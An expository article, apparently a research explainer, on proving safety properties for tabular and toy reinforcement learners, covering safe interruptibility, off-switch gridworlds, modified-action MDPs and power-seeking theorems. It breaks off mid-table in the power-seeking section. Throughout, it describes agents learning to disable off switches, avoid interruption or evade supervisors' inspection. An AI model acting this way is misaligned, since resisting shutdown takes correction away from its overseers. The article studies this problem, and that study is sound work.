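# The research value of proving safety properties for tabular and toy reinforcement learners

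## What is a tabular learner, and what does a safety theorem about one say?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system, or agent, acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The simplest such systems are tabular learners, which store a separate number for each combination of situation and action and revise those numbers one at a time. Over roughly the past decade, some AI safety researchers have proved theorems about tabular learners and about ideal behaviour in the small decision problems that suit them. A safety theorem is a proved statement that a class of learners or policies has, lacks or cannot have some property relevant to safety, such as tolerating interruption by a human operator.

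The AI systems that worry these researchers are neural networks, not tables, and the field disagrees about whether the theorems are relevant to them. Some think that a proof about a simple case clarifies ideas that people can later apply to networks. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops a formal theory to clarify a discussion in which some researchers speculated that intelligent agents would seek power and others doubted it. Sceptics answer that the simple case is irrelevant to networks, or that it teaches people to expect the wrong things. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher Thorstad, sets out five challenges that many power-seeking theorems face.

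### A decision problem with two states

Nearly all of this work starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the usual definition: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ (gamma) of at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

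This two-state example adapts an MDP from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a gives a reward of 1, action b gives 0, and both return the agent to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward one step away counts for half, a reward two steps away for a quarter, and so on.

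A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An agent whose policy is "always a" collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that starts in state 1 and always chooses b collects 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. An optimal policy gives the highest possible expected total from every state, and here that policy is "always a".

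The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected discounted total from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. When the policy afterwards is optimal, the Q-values of the example are these:

| | action a | action b |
|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| state 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The entry for b in state 1 is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. This is slightly more than the 1.8 for an agent that always chooses b, because here the agent chooses the worse action only once. An agent with this table doesn't need to look ahead, because it can just take the action with the larger number in the row for its current state.

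### Q-learning and Sarsa

A learner begins without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities, and has to fill in the table by trial. Two algorithms for doing so recur throughout the safety literature. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ]

Sarsa waits until the learner has chosen its next action a′, and then makes this change:

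Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

The step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each rule moves the old entry towards a target, the expression in square brackets. The target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the reward that will follow. For that estimate, Q-learning uses the highest entry in the next row, whatever the learner does next, while Sarsa uses the entry for the action the learner takes next, including any random action it takes to explore.

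Suppose the table above is already correct and α is 0.1. The learner takes a in state 1, collects 1, and in state 2 tries b as an experiment. Q-learning computes a target of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and leaves the entry for a in state 1 unchanged. Sarsa computes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and lowers the entry from 2 to 1.95. After three such experiments, the entry is below 1.9 and b looks like the better choice in state 1.

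Researchers therefore call Q-learning off-policy, since it can learn the value of one policy while following another, and Sarsa on-policy, since it learns the value of the policy it is following. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) uses a three-state MDP to show that this difference can change which action a learner prefers. With no exploration, the riskier of two actions is worth 75.8 and the safer one 74.9. When the agent explores half of the time, a serious mistake later on becomes likely enough that the safer action is worth more, at 58.8 against 58.6. An on-policy learner takes the chance of such mistakes into account when it values an action. The theorem on safe interruptibility, which concerns whether human interventions during training bias what an agent learns, depends on the same difference.

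### When the table converges, and what a neural network changes

Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that Q-learning's table converges to the optimal Q-values, and Singh and colleagues extended the result to Sarsa. The proofs rest on a short list of conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry in the table.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, which in practice requires that it can always get from any state to any other.
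- The step sizes for each entry shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … qualifies and a constant step size does not.
- The random variation in rewards has finite variance.

Because Sarsa learns the value of its own behaviour, its exploration must also fade, so that in the limit it always takes the action with the highest entry. Exploring with probability c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1, makes exploration fade slowly enough that Sarsa still keeps trying every action.

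The core of the argument for Q-learning is a bound on the error in its targets. If the largest error in the table is e, the one stored value in any entry's target is wrong by at most e. The target multiplies that value by γ, so on average the target is wrong by at most γe. In the two-state example, this bound is half the largest error in the table. With enough visits to every entry, the errors shrink towards zero, and the decreasing step sizes average out the noise.

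This argument depends on updating each table entry without changing the others. A neural network computes its Q-values from shared parameters instead of storing them in a table (function approximation), so an update meant for one state changes the values of many others. Correcting one error can enlarge another, so the largest error is not guaranteed to shrink.

Value estimates can diverge even without a large network. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a case with two states, one parameter θ (theta) and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The learner estimates the value of state 1 as θ and the value of state 2 as 2θ. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and the discount factor is 0.99. State 1 supplies 99% of the training data. If θ is 1, the target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the learner raises θ to close the gap. But this also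 raises the estimate for state 2, which moves the target further away. On average, each update multiplies θ by about 1 + 0.97α, where α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, the estimate more than doubles in eight updates and keeps growing. If the learner had used a table, the same data would have made the entry for state 2 decay slowly towards zero, and the entry for state 1 would have followed it.

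This failure requires function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates (bootstrapping), and data from a distribution other than the one the policy would produce. Textbooks call this combination the deadly triad. In the lecture note's example, on-policy data would come almost entirely from state 2, and the estimates would converge. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that off-policy learning with nonlinear approximators such as neural networks could also make Q-values diverge.

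Combining all three ingredients risks instability but does not guarantee it. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values with a neural network, combines them and became one of the field's best-known successes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits two engineering techniques, replaying stored experience and computing targets from a separate copy of the network. These made learning stable enough in practice without removing the underlying instability. Theory has since made some progress. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), Q-learning can be unstable even with linear function approximation, where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, but a variant with a target network and truncated values is provably stable. The general behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation is still not fully understood, according to the same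 work.

The condition about infinite visits is even less realistic. An agent that sees through a camera will hardly ever meet exactly the same image twice, let alone infinitely often. What it does in a new situation depends on how it generalises from old ones, and a table does not generalise at all. In *RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025) make this their main complaint about existing theory. They argue that discrete states carry no notion of similarity, so tabular methods leave open how a policy extends to states the learner has never seen. This gap matters for safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns behaviour in situations that training did not cover. The requirement that every state remain reachable is also a problem, because a robot that drives off a cliff cannot return to try another action. Orseau and Armstrong point out that an agent in a general environment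 may make mistakes like this, from which it cannot recover.

An engineer could impose the condition on step sizes, and Sarsa's fading exploration too, but these conditions achieve less with a network. In a table, small steps average out the noise around a target that is already approaching the right answer. In a network, small steps can make learning settle, but in general no theorem relates the values it settles on to the optimal ones. Real training runs also stop after finitely many updates, whereas these theorems all describe a limit.

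### Three meanings of "toy"

The word "toy", which critics often use to dismiss this research, covers different kinds of simplicity. A tabular learner is a simple learner, though it can face a large problem given enough memory and training time. A toy environment is a simple task, often a gridworld, in which an agent moves between the squares of a small board. Researchers build toy environments to isolate one behaviour. They can also put a large neural network in a gridworld. Objections to tabular learners don't apply to that kind of experiment, but critics can still object that the world is much larger than the board.

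A simplified model of training keeps some feature of real training that a table lacks and leaves out enough of the rest to make the mathematics solvable. Patel and colleagues study a single-layer network that receives inputs with hundreds of dimensions and makes a series of yes-or-no choices. A second network determines the right answers, and any reward comes only at the end of the series. To keep the equations tractable, they assume that the learner's actions don't affect what it sees next, which removes much of what makes reinforcement learning hard. They can then derive equations for the whole average course of learning, on inputs the learner has not seen before. A tabular MDP includes the consequences of actions but not generalisation, so which of the two models is more realistic depends on which feature of the real system matters to the question.

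### What kinds of theorem there are

The results also differ in their logical form, which affects how much a change of learner can weaken them. Guarantees, such as the convergence theorems, state that every learner in some class has a property. A guarantee no longer applies when one of its assumptions fails, even if its conclusion remains true.

A counterexample shows that a property can fail, and a single MDP is enough to provide one. An impossibility result shows that nothing of a certain kind can have the property. Counterexamples carry over to larger classes of learners more readily than guarantees do. A table is a special case of function approximation, with one parameter per entry, so a tabular counterexample also refutes any claim meant to cover all function approximators. However, it does not show how often the failure occurs, and a contrived MDP that makes a policy misbehave does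 not show that ordinary training will ever produce such a case.

The third form is a definition, which proves nothing by itself. Orseau and Armstrong's paper contains all three: a definition of safe interruptibility, a two-state MDP in which one natural candidate policy lacks the property, and a guarantee that Q-learning has it under the convergence conditions. Anyone who asks whether "the result" applies to neural networks has to say which of the three they mean.

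Whatever their form, some theorems describe optimal policies and others describe learning algorithms. Turner and colleagues proved that certain symmetries in an environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power over it, however those policies are found. Singh and colleagues' theorem instead describes a learning algorithm and what it converges to. Langlois and Everitt are unusually careful to separate the two. They study MDPs in which something alters the agent's chosen action before it is executed. They first work out which policies satisfy each of several equations that learning algorithms try to solve, then use a separate theorem to address when a tabular algorithm reaches such a solution. One natural version of Sarsa's equation has no solution in some cases, so the algorithm has nothing to converge to.

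For tabular learners, convergence theorems connect results about optimal policies to results about learning algorithms. Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values, so anything true of every optimal policy is also true, in the limit, of an agent that acts greedily on the learned table. Neural networks lack this guarantee, so applying a theorem about optimal policies to a trained network requires a separate argument that the network resembles an optimal policy in the relevant respect. Much of the disagreement over power-seeking is about whether anyone can make that argument.

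### What can transfer

A safety theorem about a tabular learner may transfer to neural networks in three ways. The theorem itself may still hold, its predictions may still be accurate, or its concepts may still apply. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A theorem about a tabular learner also applies to a neural network that satisfies its assumptions, and the conclusion then follows by proof, without an experiment. This is rare, but it happens when the proof does not depend on the learner being tabular. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation for how the average level of a trait in a model's outputs, such as flattery, changes over one training step. The change equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each output's probability. For traits that can be determined from the output alone,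 the equation holds for language models as well as tabular learners. It accounts for a change but does not forecast one, because it requires the probabilities after the step as well as before.

A prediction transfers when the theory's assumptions fail but the behaviour it predicts appears anyway. Soubki and colleagues trained a table covering 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and a trait that the reward ignored increased whenever it tended to accompany good answers. They then trained a small language model on prompts containing hints, rewarding it only for correct arithmetic. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Patel and colleagues derived a trade-off between speed and accuracy that depends on how strict the reward is, and found a similar one in networks that learned the video games Pong and Bossfight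 from pixels. The support in such cases is experimental and extends only to the systems tested and others reasonably like them. A failure to transfer is also informative, because it prompts researchers to look for the assumption responsible.

The concept transfers when people working on networks adopt a definition and can measure the property it describes or build towards it, even if the original proof does not carry over. Orseau and Armstrong defined safe interruptibility for agents whose behaviour may depend on their whole history, in environments that need not be MDPs, so the definition makes sense for a deep agent even though their Q-learning guarantee does not apply to it. But the definition refers to the limit of endless training and compares the agent with an optimal policy that nobody can compute for a large problem. To test a real system for the property, researchers must first replace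 both with something measurable, and others can reasonably ask whether the substitute still serves the definition's purpose.

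## What did the interruptibility theorem prove, and did deep agents behave as it predicted?

People who supervise a learning robot will sometimes need to stop it. If being stopped reduces its reward, the robot may learn to avoid places where people stop it, or to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by going out to fetch more. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Its owners still want it to fetch boxes, but trips outside often end without a reward, so it learns to stay in and sort.

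Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and look for a way to keep human interventions from biasing what the robot learns. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can introduce a bias of its own. For example, if people interrupt the robot only when it rains and engineers then delete those trips, the robot never learns that it rains.

### Interruptions as an imposed policy

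Their solution is to change the agent's behaviour and leave its observations and rewards alone. An interruption has three parts. An initiation function I gives the probability, in each state, of starting an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button or the robot is near a cliff. An interruption policy, such as "stop moving" or "go back inside", then takes over. Finally, a number θ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the parameter θ in the earlier divergence example) limits how often the agent complies. If the agent's own policy is π, it takes action a in state s with probability

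θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

In the agent's training record, an interruption now looks as if the robot itself chose to go back inside, and the reward for trips outside is as high as before. The number θ is a property of the agent. It is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it.

A learner is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of values of θ, rising to 1, for which the learner's own policy becomes optimal in the limit for the task without interruptions. The learner's own policy is what it would do if the interruptions stopped. The strong version requires the gap in value between this policy and the optimal one to shrink to zero, and the weak version requires this only of the average gap. Under either version, an agent that people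 have interrupted thousands of times should end up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

### The detour worth 1.8

The two-state example from the previous section shows how an agent can fail this test. With a discount factor of 0.5, always taking a is worth 2, while staying in state 1 by taking b is worth 1.8. Orseau and Armstrong add an interruption that forces the agent to take b in state 2 with probability θ. Taking b there pays 0 and leads back to state 1.

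When θ is at least 0.5, an agent whose own policy is "always a" collects 1 in state 1, then an average of at most 0.5 in state 2. Even without further interruptions, its total would be at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. An agent that always takes b in state 1 still earns 1.8, because it never enters state 2 and is never interrupted. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task therefore prefers to take b in state 1.

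The bound of 1.75 is loose because it counts only one possible interruption. If θ stays fixed and every later interruption is also counted, "always a" has a value of 2 − 2θ/3, which is about 1.67 when θ is one half. The detour is then the better choice whenever θ exceeds 0.3.

The policy that earns the most reward given the interruptions is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense, because it stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum forever. It avoids state 2 much as the robot avoids going outdoors.

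### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Suppose Q-learning has the correct table for the uninterrupted task, and an interruption forces it to take b in state 2. The entry for a in state 1 doesn't change, just as it didn't when the learner tried b in state 2 as an experiment. The interruption only gives the learner another accurate observation of what b does.

The general proof takes only a few lines because it relies mostly on the convergence theorem for Q-learning. By that theorem, the table converges to the optimal Q-values under any behaviour that keeps trying every action in every state. If exploration also fades from the agent's own policy, that policy ends up choosing the action with the highest Q-value, which is the optimal action. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible in the strong sense.

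This property lowers the agent's reward. The Q-learner in the example keeps walking into state 2, and as θ approaches 1 its rewards alternate between 1 and 0, for a discounted total of about 1.33 instead of the 1.8 it could have earned.

Sarsa's target uses the entry for the next action the agent takes, even when that action is forced. As θ approaches 1, the target for a in state 1 therefore depends on the entry for b in state 2. In state 1, the entry for a settles at 1.45 and the entry for b at 1.8, so Sarsa learns the detour.

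Orseau and Armstrong's repaired variant, Safe-Sarsa, changes one step of Sarsa. When it computes a target, it draws a next action from its own uninterrupted policy and uses the table entry for that action, even if an interruption makes the agent do something else. Interruptions therefore don't affect the targets, and the table converges to the same values that ordinary Sarsa would reach without them.

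### The price of exploring

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume the usual convergence conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action. Interruptions could break this condition. If an interruption always forced the same action in some state, the agent would never learn what the alternatives do there, so θ has to stay below 1 and approach it slowly.

Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that are slow enough. In one, the agent explores with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. A free exploratory move happens only when the agent both escapes the interruption and explores, so its probability is at least cc′/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, which is just enough to guarantee infinitely many such moves.

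The other schedule sets θ to 1 − c′/log t, where t is the time step. With c′ equal to 1, the agent still disobeys the button about 7% of the time after a million steps and about 5% of the time after a billion. A smaller c′ makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

Orseau and Armstrong also went beyond MDPs. They modified an idealised agent, which no computer could run, that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, and proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. Some writers had worried that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They offered their agent as a counterexample, showing that great learning ability does not by itself imply resistance. But they could not say whether every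 algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, and named policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of learning values, as a doubtful case.

### What readers made of it

Newspapers reported the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), calls this description misleading, because installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

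MIRI, an AI safety research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, more modestly presented interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility, the tendency of an agent to help its operators maintain, correct or replace it. Earlier work on "utility indifference" had aimed to make agents indifferent to people changing their goals, while Orseau and Armstrong aimed to make them indifferent to people overriding their everyday behaviour.

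Forum readers at the time raised sharper doubts. One read the paper as a way to spare the agent a particular distraction during training, and thought the harder problem was designing an interruption the agent would not try to avoid. Another worried about θ, because if an agent has to ignore the button some of the time to learn, people can't rely on the button in an emergency. A third imagined an agent that guessed its makers had installed an off switch and acted against it in advance.

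The worry about θ applies to the theorem as stated, but a designer who cares less about guaranteed convergence could set θ to 1. The worry about guessing is more serious. Q-learning ignores interruptions because its updates don't represent them, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that learns about off switches in some other way, such as by reading about them.

### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the guarantee can also fail when an agent learns alongside others. In their example, Adam's self-driving car travels in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns to follow closely because this stops Adam from braking.

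With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle on an optimum. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore dropped the optimality requirement. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often as θ rises to 1. It also requires that the probabilities of the next update, given the current tables, state and action, not depend on θ.

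Q-learning agents meet this definition if they store a value for every combination of all the agents' actions. Agents that track only their own actions can fail it even in a game with a single state, because one agent's interruptions can change the rewards another agent learns from. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. As θ rises, the first agent comes to earn almost no reward for choosing 0, because the second agent is hardly ever free to choose it.

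El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling to every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they can all discard that step. Discarding data is safe in their model because whether an interruption happens does not depend on where the action would have led.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments. NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted it, published three reviews. One reviewer objected to a "very limited setting" and suggested adding some experiments. The same reviewer asked what prevented extending the analysis to function approximation, and called the absence of on-policy methods a major omission. The other two reviewers were favourable, though one pointed out that cars of different brands might not share their interruption signals, and asked whether the new definition implied the old one or the reverse.

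### Early tests on a cart and a pole

Möhn, an independent experimenter, made the first attempts to see what learners do in practice, using linear function approximation, which lies between a table and a deep network. In the notebook *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn trained variants of both algorithms to balance a pole on a moving cart. An interruption ended the attempt whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right of centre. Möhn first reported that interrupted Sarsa spent four to six times as many time steps on the left as uninterrupted Sarsa, and that interrupted Q-learning spent two to three times as many as its uninterrupted version. Möhn later marked the notebook as outdated because the results varied greatly between runs and the conclusions did not seem to hold up.

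In a revised notebook with ten times as much data, Möhn found that interruptions moved the average position of both learners to the left, from −0.056 to −0.116 for Sarsa and from −0.074 to −0.160 for Q-learning. These shifts are small compared with the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.49, and Möhn ended with "more questions than answers".

Q-learning moved further than Sarsa, but this is not evidence against the theorem. The theorem covers interruptions that impose another policy, whereas Möhn reset the cart and started a new attempt. Resets also complicate the measurement, because even a cart that wandered at random would spend less time on the right if someone kept removing it from there. Möhn tried to correct for this by ignoring everything that happened after an uninterrupted cart crossed the same line, but was not sure that the correction was enough.

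The notebooks do illustrate a practical problem, because Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee does not cover ending the episode, which is probably the most natural way for an engineer to program an interruption.

### The first deep test

Later in 2017, a DeepMind team that included Orseau built a set of small boards, each meant to isolate one safety problem, and tested deep agents on them (Leike, Martic et al., *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017). On the off-switch board, a robot has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point at every step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the robot half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

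The reward strongly favours pressing the button. A robot that ignores it scores about −100 in half of its episodes, while pressing it takes only a few extra steps. Pressing the button raises the average score by more than 60 points an episode. Leike and colleagues also scored the agents with a safety measure hidden from the agents. It counted only uninterrupted episodes, so it was highest for an agent that took the direct route and left the button alone.

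Leike and colleagues trained two agents: A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts a policy network directly, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of the deep Q-network (DQN). A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the researchers had expected from Orseau and Armstrong's theory. The effect in their plots was a difference of only 4 points. This difference probably reflects the few extra steps to the button, so it measures the length of the detour, not how strongly A2C was inclined to take it.

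Rainbow passed only after Leike and colleagues changed its code to record the action it actually took rather than the one it chose. If Rainbow tries to go left and the interruption makes it go up instead, it stays where it is. Recording "up" lets Rainbow learn, correctly, that going up from this cell achieves nothing. If the training record contains "left" instead, Rainbow learns that going left fails half of the time, and so treats the interruption as a property of the corridor.

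Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before it uses its own estimate of the rest. Those steps include random and forced actions, which makes Rainbow partly on-policy, so the experimenters also limited it to one step. This change made the agent that ignored the button more like the Q-learning in the theorem.

### Whisky and gold

The same indifference is harmful on another of their boards. A robot heading for a gold coin worth 50 points can drink a flask of whisky on the way for an extra 5. It then acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The extra points aren't worth the delay, and a robot that learns from its own drunken behaviour will find this out.

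Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning computes its targets as if the best action will always follow, so it values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to avoid the whisky. Ordinary Rainbow also learned to avoid it quickly when its usual practice of summing rewards over three steps was switched on.

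This comparison is cleaner than the one on the off-switch board because it changes only the update rule. A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways, including how they explore and whether they learn a policy or values, and any of these might have contributed to the difference in how they treated the button.

Both results come from very small experiments. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the boards were no larger than ten by ten cells. The team trained each agent for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C was unstable. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that their safety measure only approximates Orseau and Armstrong's definition, and fails if an agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. They also warned that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

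### The objective matters, not the on-policy label

Langlois and Everitt disproved the simple rule, suggested by the two boards, that on-policy learners respond to interruptions and off-policy learners ignore them. Their modified-action MDP extends the ordinary MDP with a function that gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is the probability that π assigns to a in s.

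Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case of this model. The function may depend on the agent's whole policy, not just its choice in the current state, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. Other examples are a worn-out motor that no longer carries out some actions reliably, and a policy that loses accuracy when engineers compress it for cheaper hardware.

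Langlois and Everitt then compared four objectives that a learning algorithm might pursue. All four lead to optimal policies in an ordinary MDP, but they lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

- **Reward maximisation** looks for the policy that earns the most reward in practice, with the modifications included. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and favour those that score well, work this way.
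- **Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. It values each action by its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The function that modifies actions does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as if there were no modifications.
- **Virtual policy value** uses the next action that the agent's own policy would choose. Its solution also ignores modifications. Virtual Sarsa pursues this objective, and it computes its targets in the same way as Safe-Sarsa.
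- **Empirical policy value** uses the next action that the agent really executes. Empirical Sarsa, which pursues this objective, takes account of modifications at later steps but ignores any modification to the action it is choosing now.

A method's response to interruption can't be predicted just from whether it is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but all three respond differently, and Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

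The objectives also differ in which ways of resisting modification they encourage. An agent may steer the world towards states where modifications reduce its reward less, for example by disabling an off switch. It may also adapt its policy, for example so that a supervisor who inspects it finds nothing to object to. Reward maximisation gives an agent a reason to do both. Empirical policy value gives it a reason only to steer the world, and the other two objectives give it no reason to do either.

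The empirical objective is the version of Sarsa's equation that, as mentioned earlier, sometimes has no solution. In one example, a supervisor substitutes a low-reward action only when the agent is certain to repeat a high-reward one. While the agent is less than certain to repeat it, repeating looks like the best choice, so the agent moves towards certainty. Once it is certain, the supervisor steps in and repeating becomes a bad choice, so no policy is optimal given how the supervisor responds to it.

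Langlois and Everitt proved that tabular versions of Q-learning and the two kinds of Sarsa converge to the solutions of their objectives, where these exist, if the learner keeps visiting every state and action. No exploration rule can guarantee those visits under arbitrary modifications, because a supervisor might block some action every time. Orseau and Armstrong had used the slowly rising θ to rule this case out. Langlois and Everitt cover many more kinds of intervention but assume that the exploration requirement is met.

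### Leaving the switch alone and drinking the whisky

They tested the four algorithms on versions of the two DeepMind boards, with these results:

| Algorithm | Type | Objective | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | off-policy | Bellman optimality | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | on-policy | virtual policy value | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | on-policy | empirical policy value | yes | no |
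| Evolution strategies | on-policy | reward maximisation | yes | no |

Some algorithms left the off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both. The switch and the whisky both change which actions the agent executes, and each algorithm either accounts for such changes or ignores them. People want an agent to ignore the switch's effect on its actions but account for the whisky's, and the learning rule does not distinguish between the two.

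The table shows what each algorithm was most likely to do at its first decision after 100 million training steps. Langlois and Everitt had shrunk the whisky board to make learning easier. Random moves do less harm on a small board, so they also biased the drunken moves away from the goal. Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training, and individual runs alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt thought the fixed learning rate probably caused this. The convergence theorem requires learning rates that shrink, so even a simple learner can drift from the predicted behaviour when run with ordinary settings.

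In a third environment, where a supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act for real, the algorithms again differed as expected from their objectives.

A designer can get the right behaviour on both boards by choosing which action goes into the training record. If the record contains the action the agent intended, Q-learning treats the agent's drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask. If it contains the action the agent executed, Q-learning ignores the interruption. So the designer has to decide, for each kind of intervention, whether the agent should learn from it. This method works only when the modification depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it fails for a supervisor who reacts to the agent's policy as a whole.

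### How much transferred

The guarantee for Q-learning doesn't transfer to Rainbow. In a table, interruptions change how often the learner visits each entry, which affects how quickly the entry converges but not the value it converges to. In a neural network, states share parameters, and the states the agent visits more often have more influence on them. Interruptions could therefore bias a network even if every individual target were correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues warned that a network might overfit the states that interruptions push the agent into. For future work, they suggested training the network more often on experience gathered long after the last interruption.

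The prediction held on two small boards with a suitably adjusted deep agent. This is evidence that the mechanism can still work with function approximation, though it doesn't show how often it will. The deep results also don't show that being on-policy was the cause. Rainbow with a Sarsa update was on-policy, but its update also used the next action it actually executed, so its avoidance of the whisky fits Langlois and Everitt's explanation equally well. A deep version of Virtual Sarsa would separate the two explanations, because it is on-policy and should still drink the whisky.

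A2C's behaviour is harder to derive from the theory. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether policy search is safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorems cover algorithms that learn tables of values. Leike and colleagues state that policy-gradient methods, which include A2C, are not safely interruptible unless modified. Developers also usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, so the theorem about Q-learning gives no reason to expect those models to be safely interruptible. Only experiments on the models themselves can show how they respond to shutdown.

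The concept has had the widest influence. El Mhamdi and colleagues adapted the definition to groups of agents, Leike and colleagues turned it into a test, and Langlois and Everitt extended it to interventions unrelated to off switches. Each changed the definition but kept the distinction between the action an agent chooses and the action it executes. That distinction was also useful in practice, since Rainbow ignored the off switch only once its training record contained the executed action.

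## What do the power-seeking theorems show about trained agents?

The power-seeking theorems concern whether most goals would give a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had argued that certain means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals would probably pursue them. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute by fixing the environment of an MDP, varying the reward function, and working out what the optimal policies look like.

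### A definition of power

In the model behind the power-seeking theorems, reward depends only on the agent's current state. Each policy produces a list of discounted visit counts, one for each state. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its state's reward. An agent's options in a given state are the different lists it can produce from there.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from it. For each reward function R in some range, they take the best value the agent can get, V*, and subtract the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. They then average over the reward functions and rescale:

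POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to any of three states, but can never leave the one it picks, has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more power.

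### One shutdown state against three rooms

Imagine a robot that can either let its owner shut it down or keep running. If it keeps running, it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its end state matters. Shutdown and the three locations have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order.

There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, because the other three rewards can go to the rooms in six orders. Shutdown is therefore best in six cases, and carrying on is best in the other 18.

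The proof reaches this kind of result by swapping rewards. It starts with any assignment in which shutdown is best and exchanges the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms:

| | shutdown | kitchen | hall | garden | best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
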